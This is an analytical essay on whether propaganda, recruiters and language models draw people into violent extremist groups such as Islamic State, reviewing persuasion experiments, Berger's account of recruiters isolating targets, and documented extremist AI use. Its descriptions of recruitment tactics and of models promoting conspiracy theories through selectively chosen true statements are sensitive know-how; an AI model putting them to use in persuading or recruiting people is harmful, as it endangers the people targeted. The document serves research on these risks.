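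More than half of the respondents had watched an Islamic State video before the survey, and 759 had seen more than ten. Only 34 respondents had a positive view of the group. Evidently many people can watch this material, and even enjoy parts of it, without becoming supporters.

The survey cannot show whether the clips changed anyone's mind, because it did not compare respondents' attitudes before and after watching, or with the attitudes of people who had not watched. Its percentages also cannot be generalised to all young people, because respondents were volunteers, many of them students on courses about crime or terrorism, and only 135 said they were Muslim. Sympathisers in Britain also had good reason to hide their views.

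In *Studying the Impact of ISIS Propaganda Campaigns*, Mitts, Phillips and Walter (2022) used software to classify Islamic State's videos by content and examined how users who followed the group on Twitter responded to each kind. Videos that presented the benefits of joining, such as comradeship and a religious life, increased expressions of support. Videos of brutal violence reduced such expressions, except among the most extreme supporters.

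This is better evidence of an effect than a single survey, because the researchers could follow posts over time. But they did not randomly assign who saw which video, and other events in the same days could also have affected what people wrote. They measured support on Twitter, and praising Islamic State online is very different from travelling to Syria, which is the distinction between opinion and action in the two-pyramids model.

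Wolfowicz and colleagues' review brings together a much larger body of work. Only its four experiments, with their average shift of 0.08 of a standard deviation, can support a causal claim. In the observational studies, the relationships with exposure to radical content online were stronger:

| Relationship | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Passive exposure and radical attitudes | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.31 |
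| Active exposure and radical attitudes | 0.22 | 0.15 to 0.29 |
| Passive exposure and radical behaviour | 0.23 | 0.12 to 0.33 |
| Active exposure and radical behaviour | 0.28 | 0.21 to 0.36 |

"Active" exposure includes searching for radical content or communicating about it, while "passive" exposure includes coming across it. A correlation of 0.24 means that exposure statistically accounts for about 6% of the variation in attitudes. The correlation between ordinary television viewing and radical attitudes was about zero.

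Self-selection could explain these correlations, and a radical friend could lead someone both to watch more extremist material and to hold more extreme views. We can't treat 0.08 as the true effect and attribute the rest to self-selection, because a standardised difference and a correlation are on different scales, and brief experiments provide little evidence about the effect of watching Islamic State videos every evening for months.

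### The magic bullet and the extreme tail

The newspaper's account of the London schoolgirls resembles the old "magic bullet" or "hypodermic needle" theory of mass media, according to which a message has the same powerful effect on every member of a passive audience. People associate the theory with fears about propaganda and radio between the world wars, although historians doubt that many serious researchers ever believed it in so simple a form.

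Research in the 1940s made the idea hard to defend. Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues interviewed 600 voters in Erie County, Ohio, repeatedly during the 1940 presidential campaign. Fewer than one in ten switched sides, and campaign messages mostly strengthened existing preferences. People also chose messages that suited them. They often heard about the campaign from friends who followed it more closely, a pattern Lazarsfeld called the "two-step flow" of communication. He had therefore found contacts and material hard to separate long before social media existed.

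An experiment during the Second World War is even more relevant to recruitment, because it measured willingness to fight. Psychologists working for the US Army, led by Carl Hovland, showed a documentary about the Battle of Britain to some units and not to others. The viewers learned a good deal about the battle, and some of their opinions changed, but they became hardly any more willing to fight.

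Terrorism researchers mostly share this scepticism. Cottee and Cunliffe describe a consensus that extremist content cannot radicalise anyone by itself, but that sustained exposure reinforces beliefs that are already becoming extreme. They add that this consensus also lacks firm evidence.

Propaganda can matter even if its average effect is small. Very few people join violent movements, and a small shift in average sympathy can cause a much larger proportional change in the number of people at the extreme. Suppose that sympathy for a movement follows a bell curve and that the most sympathetic 100 people in every million join. The table shows what would happen if material shifted people's sympathy.

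| Effect of the material | Joiners per million |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 0.08 of a standard deviation for everyone | About 137 |
| 0.8 of a standard deviation for one person in ten, none for the others | About 266 |

The last two rows have the same average shift, but joining rises by more than a third in the second-to-last row and more than doubles in the last. An experiment that reported only the average shift could not distinguish the two cases.

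Some evidence suggests that effects vary between people. In the experiments that Wolfowicz and colleagues reviewed, the shift was somewhat larger, at 0.13 of a standard deviation, for participants with more aggressive personalities. Mitts, Phillips and Walter found a sharper difference with violent videos, which had a negative effect on most followers but drew a favourable response from the most extreme supporters. A movement might accept that result because it needs a few fighters more than many mild admirers.

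But the calculation shows only what a small effect could do. The confidence interval for the average shift runs from −0.03 to 0.19, which would correspond to between about 89 and 208 joiners per million. Sympathy may not follow a bell curve so far from the middle, and a shift measured minutes after a video may disappear by the next day.

The calculation also assumes that everyone with enough sympathy joins. If joining also requires a contact, and only one in ten people past the threshold has one, the increase in the second row falls from 37 people per million to about four. The tail argument is therefore strong against the claim that small effects are harmless, but weaker against the claim that contacts limit recruitment.

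### When friends supply the material

Personal contacts alone or material alone can explain few recruits. Arid Uka, who shot dead two American airmen at Frankfurt Airport in March 2011, appears to have been persuaded by material. Investigators found no face-to-face contact with other jihadists, and he listened to Denis Cuspert's chants immediately before the attack. But he was also connected to Cuspert on Facebook. There is no sign that Cuspert knew about the attack, but Uka could consider him a contact.

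The four people in Reynolds's German data who were clearly recruited through social media were all women, each from a different city. Their recruiters were people they talked to on social media, and each woman met up with another woman just before travelling to Turkey, so they were less isolated than their locations suggest. Personal contact was therefore a larger part of their recruitment than propaganda.

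Peter Neumann, who studies radicalisation at King's College London, compared jihadist ideology to a germ that people catch from someone they know and that online propaganda then helps grow (quoted in Cottee and Cunliffe). He also said he knew of no fighter who had gone to Syria without knowing someone who had gone before. The German and American data support his view that personal contacts were common, but they are less clear about whether the contacts came first, because few of the files record whether someone watched the videos before or after befriending other supporters.

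A friend can make material more persuasive by recommending it, explaining it or watching it too. Material can also help start a friendship, since two people who comment on the same video have found something in common. A Telegram channel may contain both the videos and the people who discuss them. A language model could write posts for such a channel. However, the evidence on personal contacts is about people, and it is not yet clear how far it applies to a chatbot that a lonely user treats as a friend.

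This overlap also makes it hard to tell from bans whether material or personal contacts cause people to join. When a platform closes an extremist channel, it removes the videos and separates the subscribers at the same time. If fewer of them then join a group, the cause could be the missing videos, the lost friendships or both. A platform would learn more by deleting the videos from some channels and leaving the conversations alone, but it would knowingly leave extremists in touch with each other.

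## Tailored persuasion by recruiters and by language models

A recruiter who answers a young man's questions in a private chat is a personal contact, and the answers are also recruitment material written for one reader. Until a few years ago, only a person could write such answers. A language model can now write some of them, but how much this adds to recruitment depends on which kind of tailoring leads people to join.

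A group can tailor material to an audience using only general facts about that audience, such as its language and slang. Tailoring material to one reader's traits requires facts about him, perhaps his age, his religion and a post about losing his job. Tailoring in conversation can start with no facts about the person, because he reveals them as he talks.

Videos and conversations also differ in how much work it takes to reach more people. Once supporters have subtitled a video in Bengali, another thousand people can watch it without any extra work by the supporters. Another thousand conversations take a thousand times as much work as one, at least when people hold them.

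### How Islamic State's recruiters worked

J. M. Berger's *Tailored Online Interventions* (2015), an article for the Combating Terrorism Center, describes how Islamic State's supporters recruited Americans and Europeans. Berger drew on court documents and on about 1,600 Twitter accounts belonging to the group's supporters and recruiters and to people they followed. He argues that "passive material can only take the typical radicalization so far", and that small teams of supporters took it further by giving a few people a great deal of attention.

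Either side could make the first contact. Supporters looked for receptive people in both radical and ordinary online communities, and made themselves easy to find for anyone who was curious. That curiosity often came from mainstream news coverage rather than the group's own posts. Supporters often just answered questions in a friendly way and waited.

Recruiters then formed a small circle around the person, kept in constant contact, and encouraged distrust of outsiders, including Muslims with mainstream beliefs. Twitter's suspensions may have worsened this isolation, because people who returned with a new account often followed fewer accounts and dropped the mainstream ones. Some of the conversation usually moved to private channels. At some point a recruiter judged what the person was most willing to do for the group, whether posting online, emigrating to its territory or carrying out an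 attack, and encouraged it.

Berger presents these steps as elements that recruiters could choose from, so his model is looser than Moghaddam's staircase. Recruiters were suspicious when people opened a new account and immediately asked for a private conversation, but they frequently agreed. Specific guidance about an attack appears to have been rare.

All this took a lot of labour. Recruiters often posted 50 or 60 tweets a day, and a few sometimes passed 250, so a target could find company at any hour. When a conversation went beyond first contact, at least one formal member of the group typically took part, and often as many as four or five did. Berger doesn't count the hours, but if five people each gave a target half an hour a day for three months, that would come to about 225 hours. At that rate, one full-time recruiter could handle roughly nine targets a year.

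Berger could see public posts but few of the private conversations, where he thinks the actual recruiting took place. He doesn't report how many targets joined, so his data cannot provide a success rate.

In May 2015 two gunmen attacked a contest for drawings of Muhammad in Garland, Texas. Berger reports that several accounts had urged supporters to act in the days before the attack, and that one of them belonged to an American who was only pretending to support Islamic State. He doesn't show that either gunman read the impostor's post. But the impostor was convincing, which matters for chatbots because it suggests that an account can take part in a circle of supporters without a real supporter behind it.

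### Whether AI-written text passes as genuine

An impostor in an extremist subculture has to use slang and references that outsiders easily get wrong. In *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible*, Baele, Naserian and Katz (2024) tested whether a language model could imitate this language. They generated paragraphs in the style of Islamic State's magazines and posts in the style of forums for incels, men who build an identity around their lack of a sexual partner and often blame women for it. Experts gave the texts high credibility ratings, and even leading specialists found them confusing.

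The process of producing these texts was less impressive than their ratings. CREST's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*, Baele's report on this work, describes some of the output as junk. Most of the rest looked credible only after someone who knew the jargon had corrected mistakes, such as inconsistent locations. Longer texts needed more correction. The models were old, though, and current models can write long, coherent texts, so a group would probably have to do much less editing today.

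Experts who find a text credible are judging whether an extremist could have written it. The text may still not persuade anyone, since genuine propaganda can be dull. Even when people judge persuasiveness directly, their judgements rarely match how far a message changes minds, as Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. The study by Baele and his colleagues therefore supports the claim that models can tailor text to an extremist audience, but it doesn't show that the text would win recruits.

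### What personal data adds

In political experiments, using a reader's personal data to tailor messages has added little to their persuasive effect, although many warnings about AI propaganda concern such tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) collected demographic and political details from 8,587 participants and had GPT-4 write messages for them on four political issues. Tailored messages raised support for the chosen position by 4.8 percentage points and untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Margetts said in a University of Oxford statement (2024) that the result challenged "grand claims" by technology leaders about microtargeting.

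*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to find the opposite. In the study, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, which in some debates had personal information about its opponent. When GPT-4 had this information and the two sides were not equally persuasive, it was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time. The paper also reports this result as an 81.2% increase in the odds of agreement (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%), since 64.4 to 35.6 is about 1.81 to 1.

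The working paper *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4's lead over humans was smaller and not statistically significant without personal information. Testing whether the information made the difference requires comparing the two conditions directly, because one result can be significant and the other not even when the gap between them is small.

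The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), makes that comparison. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and researchers trained others on data that also included age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalisation method added more than one point.

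In two experiments on donations, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that appeals written for the wrong kind of reader did worse than generic ones, while correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one experiment. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that findings on personalisation conflict because researchers define it differently, from demographic details to personality and style of speech.

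The results count against the fear that a leaked list of names and ages would make propaganda much more effective. They are less informative about a recruiter who has talked to someone for weeks and knows what that person is ashamed of. The recruiter learns this through conversation, so experiments on conversation are more relevant here than experiments that supply personal data from a database.

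### Models and human persuaders in conversation

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some participants read a 200-word message from the model instead of talking to it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

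Other researchers found no such benefit from conversation. Argyle and colleagues (2025) report that neither talking with an AI nor microtargeting persuaded people much more than a single generic message. In two experiments with about 10,400 people, Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that chatbots were roughly as persuasive as a video of a teacher or a political advertisement lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

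How much the chatbots wrote may explain part of the conflict. Chen, Kalla and colleagues told their chatbot to listen and build rapport, and it wrote about 260 to 280 words in a typical conversation. In a later study, chatbots instructed to provide information averaged 294 words per reply.

That study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared models with people who had strong incentives to win. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or a model. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers. The table shows how far each group moved political opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

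| Human persuaders | Their effect (percentage points) | AI's lead over them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead vanished when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of humans and models, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. The models' advantage therefore seems to come from how much information they can produce, whether or not it is accurate.

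Recruiters in Berger's account gave people attention and a place in a circle of friends, and it isn't clear that more facts would have helped them recruit. By contrast, the human persuaders in the experiment were strangers who talked for a quarter of an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI might have no advantage over someone the listener already knows and trusts, as a recruiter is after three months.

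The effects of one conversation also fade, though at quite different rates in different studies.

| Study | Effect soon after | Effect later | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Kalla and colleagues (immigration) | 0.36 on a five-point scale | 0.21 | 5 weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 (political issues) | Full effect | 36% to 42% of it | 1 month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 (political issues) | 12.9 percentage points | 1.9 | 5 to 10 months |

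This fading may not matter much to a recruiter, because he comes back the next day. A chatbot could do the same, but it is unclear whether repeated conversations would strengthen the effect, maintain it or just bore people. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

### Talking people out of conspiracy beliefs, and into them

Conspiracy theories resemble extremist beliefs more than opinions on tuition fees do, because many extremist movements blame their group's troubles on a hidden enemy. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the reduction lasted at least two months.

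The same method can also promote conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and assigned each to a model that argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o with almost no safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. The two effects did not differ significantly in size, although very large drops in belief were more common than very large increases.

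When researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, its attempts to promote a theory raised belief by just 4.6 points, while its attempts to debunk one worked about as well as before. The remaining effect shows that a model can mislead people by carefully selecting true statements.

Corrections also worked. After the first experiment, a second conversation rebutted the false claims, and belief fell to about six points below where it had started. But participants heard the correction straight away, whereas the recruiters Berger described encouraged their targets to distrust the people who might have corrected them.

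*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments run in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The 1,514 participants all suspected a conspiracy. Discussing the theories with a model lowered belief in them by about seven points more than discussing an unrelated topic with it. In the Kirk experiment, the researchers also measured support for political violence, which did not change.

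This could mean that conspiracy beliefs and support for violence are only loosely connected, but the evidence is weak. Support for violence was already so low that it had little room to fall, and the conversations with the model were not aimed at changing it. An experiment designed to raise support for violence would be more informative but much harder to justify.

### From political opinions to joining a violent group

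These findings fall well short of showing that a chatbot could recruit for a violent movement. That conclusion needs four more assumptions: that what changes opinions also gets people to join, that potential recruits respond as survey participants do, that they would have the conversation without being paid, and that the social consequences of joining would not stop them. These assumptions are mostly false for a randomly chosen adult, but they are harder to dismiss for someone who already sympathises with a movement and has come looking for it.

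Conversations that change opinions more may not lead to more action, even for harmless causes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models encourage 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, which required a name and an email address. The share who signed rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, so models can influence people's actions as well as their stated opinions. But the versions of the conversation that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero.

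A developer therefore can't take a model's effect on opinions as a measure of its effect on behaviour. The 12.8-point rise in petition signing doesn't transfer to recruitment either. A rise that large is possible because many people are willing to sign a petition. If one person in 10,000 joins a violent group, a conversation that doubled the rate would raise it by only 0.01 percentage points. Signing also takes a minute, while a person who joins can lose their freedom or their life.

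Potential recruits also differ from paid survey participants, who are adults with mostly ordinary views, and it isn't obvious whether this makes recruits easier or harder to persuade. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found, among 336 people, that moderates seemed easier to convince, while people with more extreme views could become entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them. The finding about entrenchment may not apply to recruitment, because a movement's chatbot would agree with its sympathisers.

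The petition study is more worrying. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas signing increased mainly among those who already did. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret this as the difference between persuading people and mobilising them. Recruiters mostly mobilise, since the people they talk to have often already shown an interest. If the pattern holds for violent movements, we could infer little about a model's effect on sympathisers from its failure to convert ordinary people. However, the analysis was exploratory, and nobody knows whether the pattern extends to actions with serious personal consequences.

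Paid attention is the easiest of the four premises to check. Chen, Kalla and colleagues advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people a dollar to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. An experiment that pays everyone to talk for a quarter of an hour leaves out the step of getting people to engage, which may be the hardest one. But some of the people in Berger's account sought out recruiters themselves, and the low response to an advertisement is a poor guide to what they would do.

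Fear of social consequences seems to hold people back from publicly supporting a belief even when the stakes are low. In the last experiment on promoting conspiracy theories, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points and Grok 4 by 21. The share of people willing to post in favour of the theory rose by only about nine points with each model, and neither rise was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people were careful because sharing false claims can damage their reputation. The consequences of publicly supporting Islamic State would be far worse.

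But whether an opinion meets with social disapproval depends on who hears it. Inside the small circles that Berger describes, a post in support of the group earned approval, and leaving the circle would have meant losing friends. If recruiters could first replace the people who would disapprove, they did not have to persuade anyone to endure strong disapproval. None of the experiments tested whether a chatbot can do this. A chatbot that is someone's only confidant might make it easier for him to hold an opinion that he never voices to anyone else, but it can't give him a reputation among people he admires.

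### When conversations are the scarce resource

A chatbot could be a much worse recruiter than a person and still bring in more people. Suppose a hypothetical group's videos reach 1 million viewers and 10,000 of them write to the group. That 1% response rate is close to what Chen, Kalla and colleagues got with their advertisement. If the group's recruiters have time to talk to 200 of these people and 5% of those join, the group gains 10 members. If each conversation took 225 hours, the 200 conversations would occupy more than 20 full-time recruiters for a year.

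| | People who respond | Conversations | Share of those who join | Joiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters only | 10,000 | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Ten times as much content | 100,000 | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| A chatbot talks to everyone | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 |
| Chatbot and ten times as much content | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.5% | 500 |

In the second row, ten times as much content reaches ten times as many people, which is a generous assumption given how hard Islamic State has found it to get its material seen. But no more people join, because the recruiters have no time for the additional 90,000 people who respond. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* lists propaganda at scale and speed among the main concerns about generative AI. In this example, the extra propaganda would be harmless by itself, but it would matter once a chatbot could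 answer everyone who responds.

Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that the impact of digital content depends on how many people it reaches as well as how persuasive it is per person. The chatbot holds 50 times as many conversations as the recruiters and succeeds a tenth as often, so it brings in 50 people, five times as many as they do. If it succeeded a fiftieth as often as the recruiters, or once in every 1,000 conversations, it would bring in the same number of people as they do. At a hundredth of their success rate, it would bring in only five.

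The result therefore depends on the assumption that a chatbot is at least a fiftieth as good as a recruiter at getting people to join. In the experiments on political opinions, models beat every group of human persuaders, which makes the assumption look safe. But the evidence on friends and relatives makes it look much less certain. If people join because someone they trust goes with them, the chatbot's success rate could be close to zero however well it argues.

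The example also treats everyone who responds as equally likely to join. In *How terrorists recruit online*, Berger attributes part of Islamic State's success to volume, because social media let it search through many people for the few who would act. Recruiters who choose well would therefore gain from more content after all. If choosing the best 200 from 100,000 people instead of 10,000 raised their success rate from 5% to 8%, 16 people would join instead of 10. Good selection would also make a chatbot less useful, because the people recruiters had passed over would be less likely to join. If only 20 of the original 10,000 could ever be persuaded, a chatbot could not recruit 50, however many conversations it held.

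If newcomers also need a member to vouch for them, and the group can do this for only ten people a year, then ten people join in every row of the table. Vouching protects a group against informers, so the group would have good reason not to leave it to software. But the limit applies only to people who join the group, since someone who attacks alone needs nobody to vouch for him. Berger found circumstantial evidence that recruiters who doubted a person's sincerity sometimes steered him towards acting alone, because this put their network at less risk.

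## How extremists have used language models so far

The chatbot in that example is hypothetical, but extremists already use AI for other work. It helps to separate four uses:

- translating or rewriting existing material
- making new propaganda
- talking to potential recruits
- a person's own conversations with a chatbot, with no group involved

Researchers have documented the second use far better than the others, and they have mostly found pictures and video. AI-written text is harder to spot. A video of Osama bin Laden working as a party DJ is obviously AI-made, but a leaflet that a supporter drafted with ChatGPT and then corrected looks like any other leaflet. The small number of known AI-written texts is therefore only weak evidence that extremists rarely write with AI.

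### The first experiment and the first sample

In 2020, researchers Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and warned that it could write convincing extremist text. Their tests are not evidence that extremists used it.

By 2023, Tech Against Terrorism had a sample of 5,000 AI-made items from extremist sources. This was good evidence that some extremists were experimenting with generative AI, which produces text, pictures, sound or video. But we can't tell how much they relied on it without knowing how many items the same sources posted in total.

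### Translating and rewriting

Of the uses of language models, translation would help Islamic State most if the group has plenty of material but too few people who can understand it. The evidence consists of a few cases. GNET describes one from May 2025, when a user posted a video in the main chat room of a server for Islamic State's supporters. The video came from a series of more than seventy Arabic recitations, and the case involved translation with Whisper, an OpenAI program that turns speech into text. OpenAI published Whisper in 2022 for anyone to download, so a supporter can run it without sending the company a request that it could refuse.

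Extremists have also used AI to translate or repackage articles from Islamic State's weekly newsletter, according to GNET. Supporters were already doing both by hand.

It is hard to judge how much language models have helped extremists with translation, because Google has offered free machine translation since 2006, long before chatbots. Language models probably help most with languages that older tools handled badly and with matching a group's religious vocabulary, but nobody has measured either. A useful test would compare how many languages new releases appeared in, and how quickly, before and after 2022. Ayad found supporters' outlets working in more than 20 languages in early 2025, but there is no comparable count from before ChatGPT.

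The German broadcaster DW reports on a June 2026 analysis by Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that counters online threats. They found Telegram channels devoted to AI, and saw extremists sharing prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. This is more direct evidence of language model use than AI-generated pictures are. But it doesn't show whether people who share a subscription use it to write propaganda, plan an attack or do something unrelated to extremism.

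### Making new propaganda

In March and May 2024, Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and the surrounding region claimed responsibility for major attacks in AI-made news bulletins that imitated a professional news service. Much of the AI material from 2026 is deliberately silly.

The largest recent collection of examples appears in *Generation 'Slop Jihad'* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), where Ayad works. "Slop" is a common word for low-quality AI content, and ISD uses "Slop Jihad" for slop that serves jihadist propaganda. Over six months, ISD found 150 such videos on TikTok, from 71 accounts, with more than 5.4 million views. The makers inserted jihadist attackers into AI templates that were already popular. For example, during the football World Cup, many people used AI to place themselves in the stands at a match, and jihadist supporters placed terrorists there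 instead. The most popular videos featured Zahran Hashim, who led the 2019 Easter bombings that killed 269 people in Sri Lanka.

The average video in ISD's TikTok sample had about 36,000 views. The Bengali-speaking supporter who posted eight snippets of official videos on Facebook averaged about 45,000 each without using AI. The samples come from different platforms, and ISD found its videos partly through TikTok's recommendations, which probably favour popular ones. The comparison therefore can't show which kind of video does better, but it doesn't suggest that AI has given supporters an unusually large audience.

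ISD sorts the video makers into three communities. The "purists" support Islamic State, al-Qaeda or a similar group and make AI versions of its propaganda, such as official news bulletins in the style of Japanese animation. The second, which calls itself "Total Christian Death", belongs to an online fandom of mass killers and mostly mocks Christian victims. The third consists of trolls who want attention and have no particular ideology. All three share and comment on one another's videos.

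So treating the 150 videos as 150 attempts to recruit jihadists is misleading. ISD's definition requires a video to serve jihadist propaganda, but ISD considers the trolls non-ideological. It also reports that makers of this content revel in past violence and do not call for more. A purist's cartoon may well be recruitment material, but a troll's video of the same attacker usually isn't. Either video could still introduce a viewer to the purists.

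Czerwinsky and Macdonald's report *Artificial Intelligence, Violent Extremism and Nihilistic Violence* (2026) compares jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists (including incels), and networks that celebrate violence for its own sake. It was published through the Christchurch Call, an initiative that governments and technology companies founded after the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand. All four groups used AI to make and edit images and videos, but for different purposes. Jihadist content mostly avoided gore, as well as human faces, which many strict Salafis think it is wrong to depict. It favoured lions, horsemen and scenes of prayer, usually with a nasheed (an Islamic chant) to make the meaning clear. Extreme-right users preferred recognisable faces and put terrorists in cute or absurd scenes, often with the number of people each had killed.

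The ISD study doesn't necessarily contradict this, even though its videos are full of jihadists' faces. ISD's researchers searched for the names of well-known attackers and ideologues, and every video they labelled as Slop Jihad featured at least one, so the sample would have missed a video of an anonymous horseman. Many of the people who made the videos were also not jihadists, and some had borrowed the far right's style.

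Even committed supporters sometimes show faces. 404 Media's *The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders* (2026) reports on Ayad's study of 500 accounts and channels, which found AI videos of the Islamic State's dead leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, giving speeches. Ayad told 404 Media that supporters also placed such leaders in flower meadows as a tribute. No editor could make these videos from old footage alone, so AI added something new. But supporters already drew hundreds of thousands of views with real recordings of dead leaders, so it is unclear how much fake ones add.

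Extremists may also benefit from AI because a group that cannot gather a large crowd can now publish a video of one. *The Use of AI by Extremist Actors on Social Media* (2026), by Violence Prevention Network, a German organisation that works to deradicalise extremists, describes Instagram accounts that its team monitored in the second quarter of 2026. A far-right account with 24,000 followers posts idealised pictures of blonde families and menacing pictures of migrants. An Islamist account with about 1,600 followers, which emerged after the government banned the group Muslim Interaktiv in November 2025, makes long animated videos, some of which depict a mass uprising against the German state. The monitoring team argues that such images make a movement look significant.

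The team presumes that AI made the images but doesn't claim to have proved it. Some of its examples also fall outside extremist movements as Berger defines them. The largest account, with more than 410,000 followers, promotes the conspiracy theory that aircraft spray the population with chemicals. Believing this requires no hostile action against an out-group, although the team notes that such messages sometimes overlap with far-right ideology.

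None of this work tested whether AI propaganda changed what viewers believed. It also covers image generators more than language models, which matter here mainly for writing captions, scripts and narration. A company that offers only a text chatbot could refuse every request for propaganda and still have little effect on visual propaganda such as the dancing terrorists.

### What a movement loses by using AI

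An extremist movement may have reasons to avoid AI even when it is cheap and works well. In *AI Extremism*, Baele and Brace (2024) argue that extremists weigh a technology's practical value against their movement's norms, and they identify two ways using AI could harm a movement. One is "legitimacy hazard", where supporters think less of a group for relying on AI. The other is "authenticity depletion", where the material or its makers come to seem fake.

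These costs overlap, and critics find them hard to tell apart. Suppose a jihadist group publishes a religious ruling that permits an attack, and followers learn that a chatbot wrote it. They may decide that the group has no real scholars and so no right to give rulings, which is a loss of legitimacy. Now suppose the group publishes a fighter's farewell letter to his mother, and followers learn that the fighter doesn't exist. They might still accept the group's authority but no longer be moved by its letters, which would be a loss of authenticity.

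The first drawback should affect jihadists especially, because their claims depend on scripture and on the standing of those who interpret it. The evidence that this deters them from using AI is mixed. ISD reports that some jihadist groups have called the use of AI an obligation while asking supporters to use it responsibly, and that younger supporters have completely ignored the guidance. If many of a group's followers willingly share cartoons of its spokesman, the drawback can't be very serious for that kind of content, though it may still be serious for a ruling or a leader's speech.

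Both drawbacks also depend on people finding out that they are talking to software, and in a short conversation they may not. Recruitment takes longer, though, and a target who discovers after three months that his closest friend in the movement is software might distrust everyone else he met through it. A recruiter who says "I was once in your position" is also using his own past as evidence, and a chatbot has no such past to draw on.

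Translation carries less risk on both counts, since a subtitled video still shows the real speaker. This could explain why supporters have used AI for translation and jokes while recruitment chatbots remain hypothetical. However, translation and jokes are also easier to produce and easier for researchers to see, so the pattern only weakly supports Baele and Brace's argument. They also saw poor quality as a risk, but expected that risk to shrink as models improved, and the models of late 2026 are far better than those of 2024.

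### The dispute over how much has changed

By the spring of 2026, sceptics about AI and terrorism had found that AI made propaganda and research on targets faster and cheaper, but they saw little sign that it had transformed terrorism. In their view, becoming a terrorist remains a social process that is hard to automate. They found no evidence that terrorist groups had used AI to tailor propaganda to individual readers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, also predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", although it lists propaganda and recruitment among the areas where AI is likely to matter most.

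One of the sceptics' better arguments is that AI makes content easier for everyone to produce. Advertisers, musicians, teenagers and anti-terrorism campaigners have the same tools and compete for the same viewers. An extremist group that doubles its output while everyone else does the same may reach no more people. This fits Islamic State's record on Twitter and Telegram. The argument applies much less to private conversations with someone who has already contacted the group.

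The strongest challenge to the sceptics came in July 2026 from Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria. They came from its two main rival factions, one of which belongs to Islamic State's network. Former members of both described using well-known chatbots to help plan, carry out and review military operations.

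They also said that foreign jihadists, some with links to Islamic State, came to train selected commanders to use these tools, and that each faction set up its own AI unit. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts the size of these units at five to 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots themselves and had to pass their questions to a commander or the unit. By contrast, anyone can make the Slop Jihad videos, and no group controls them.

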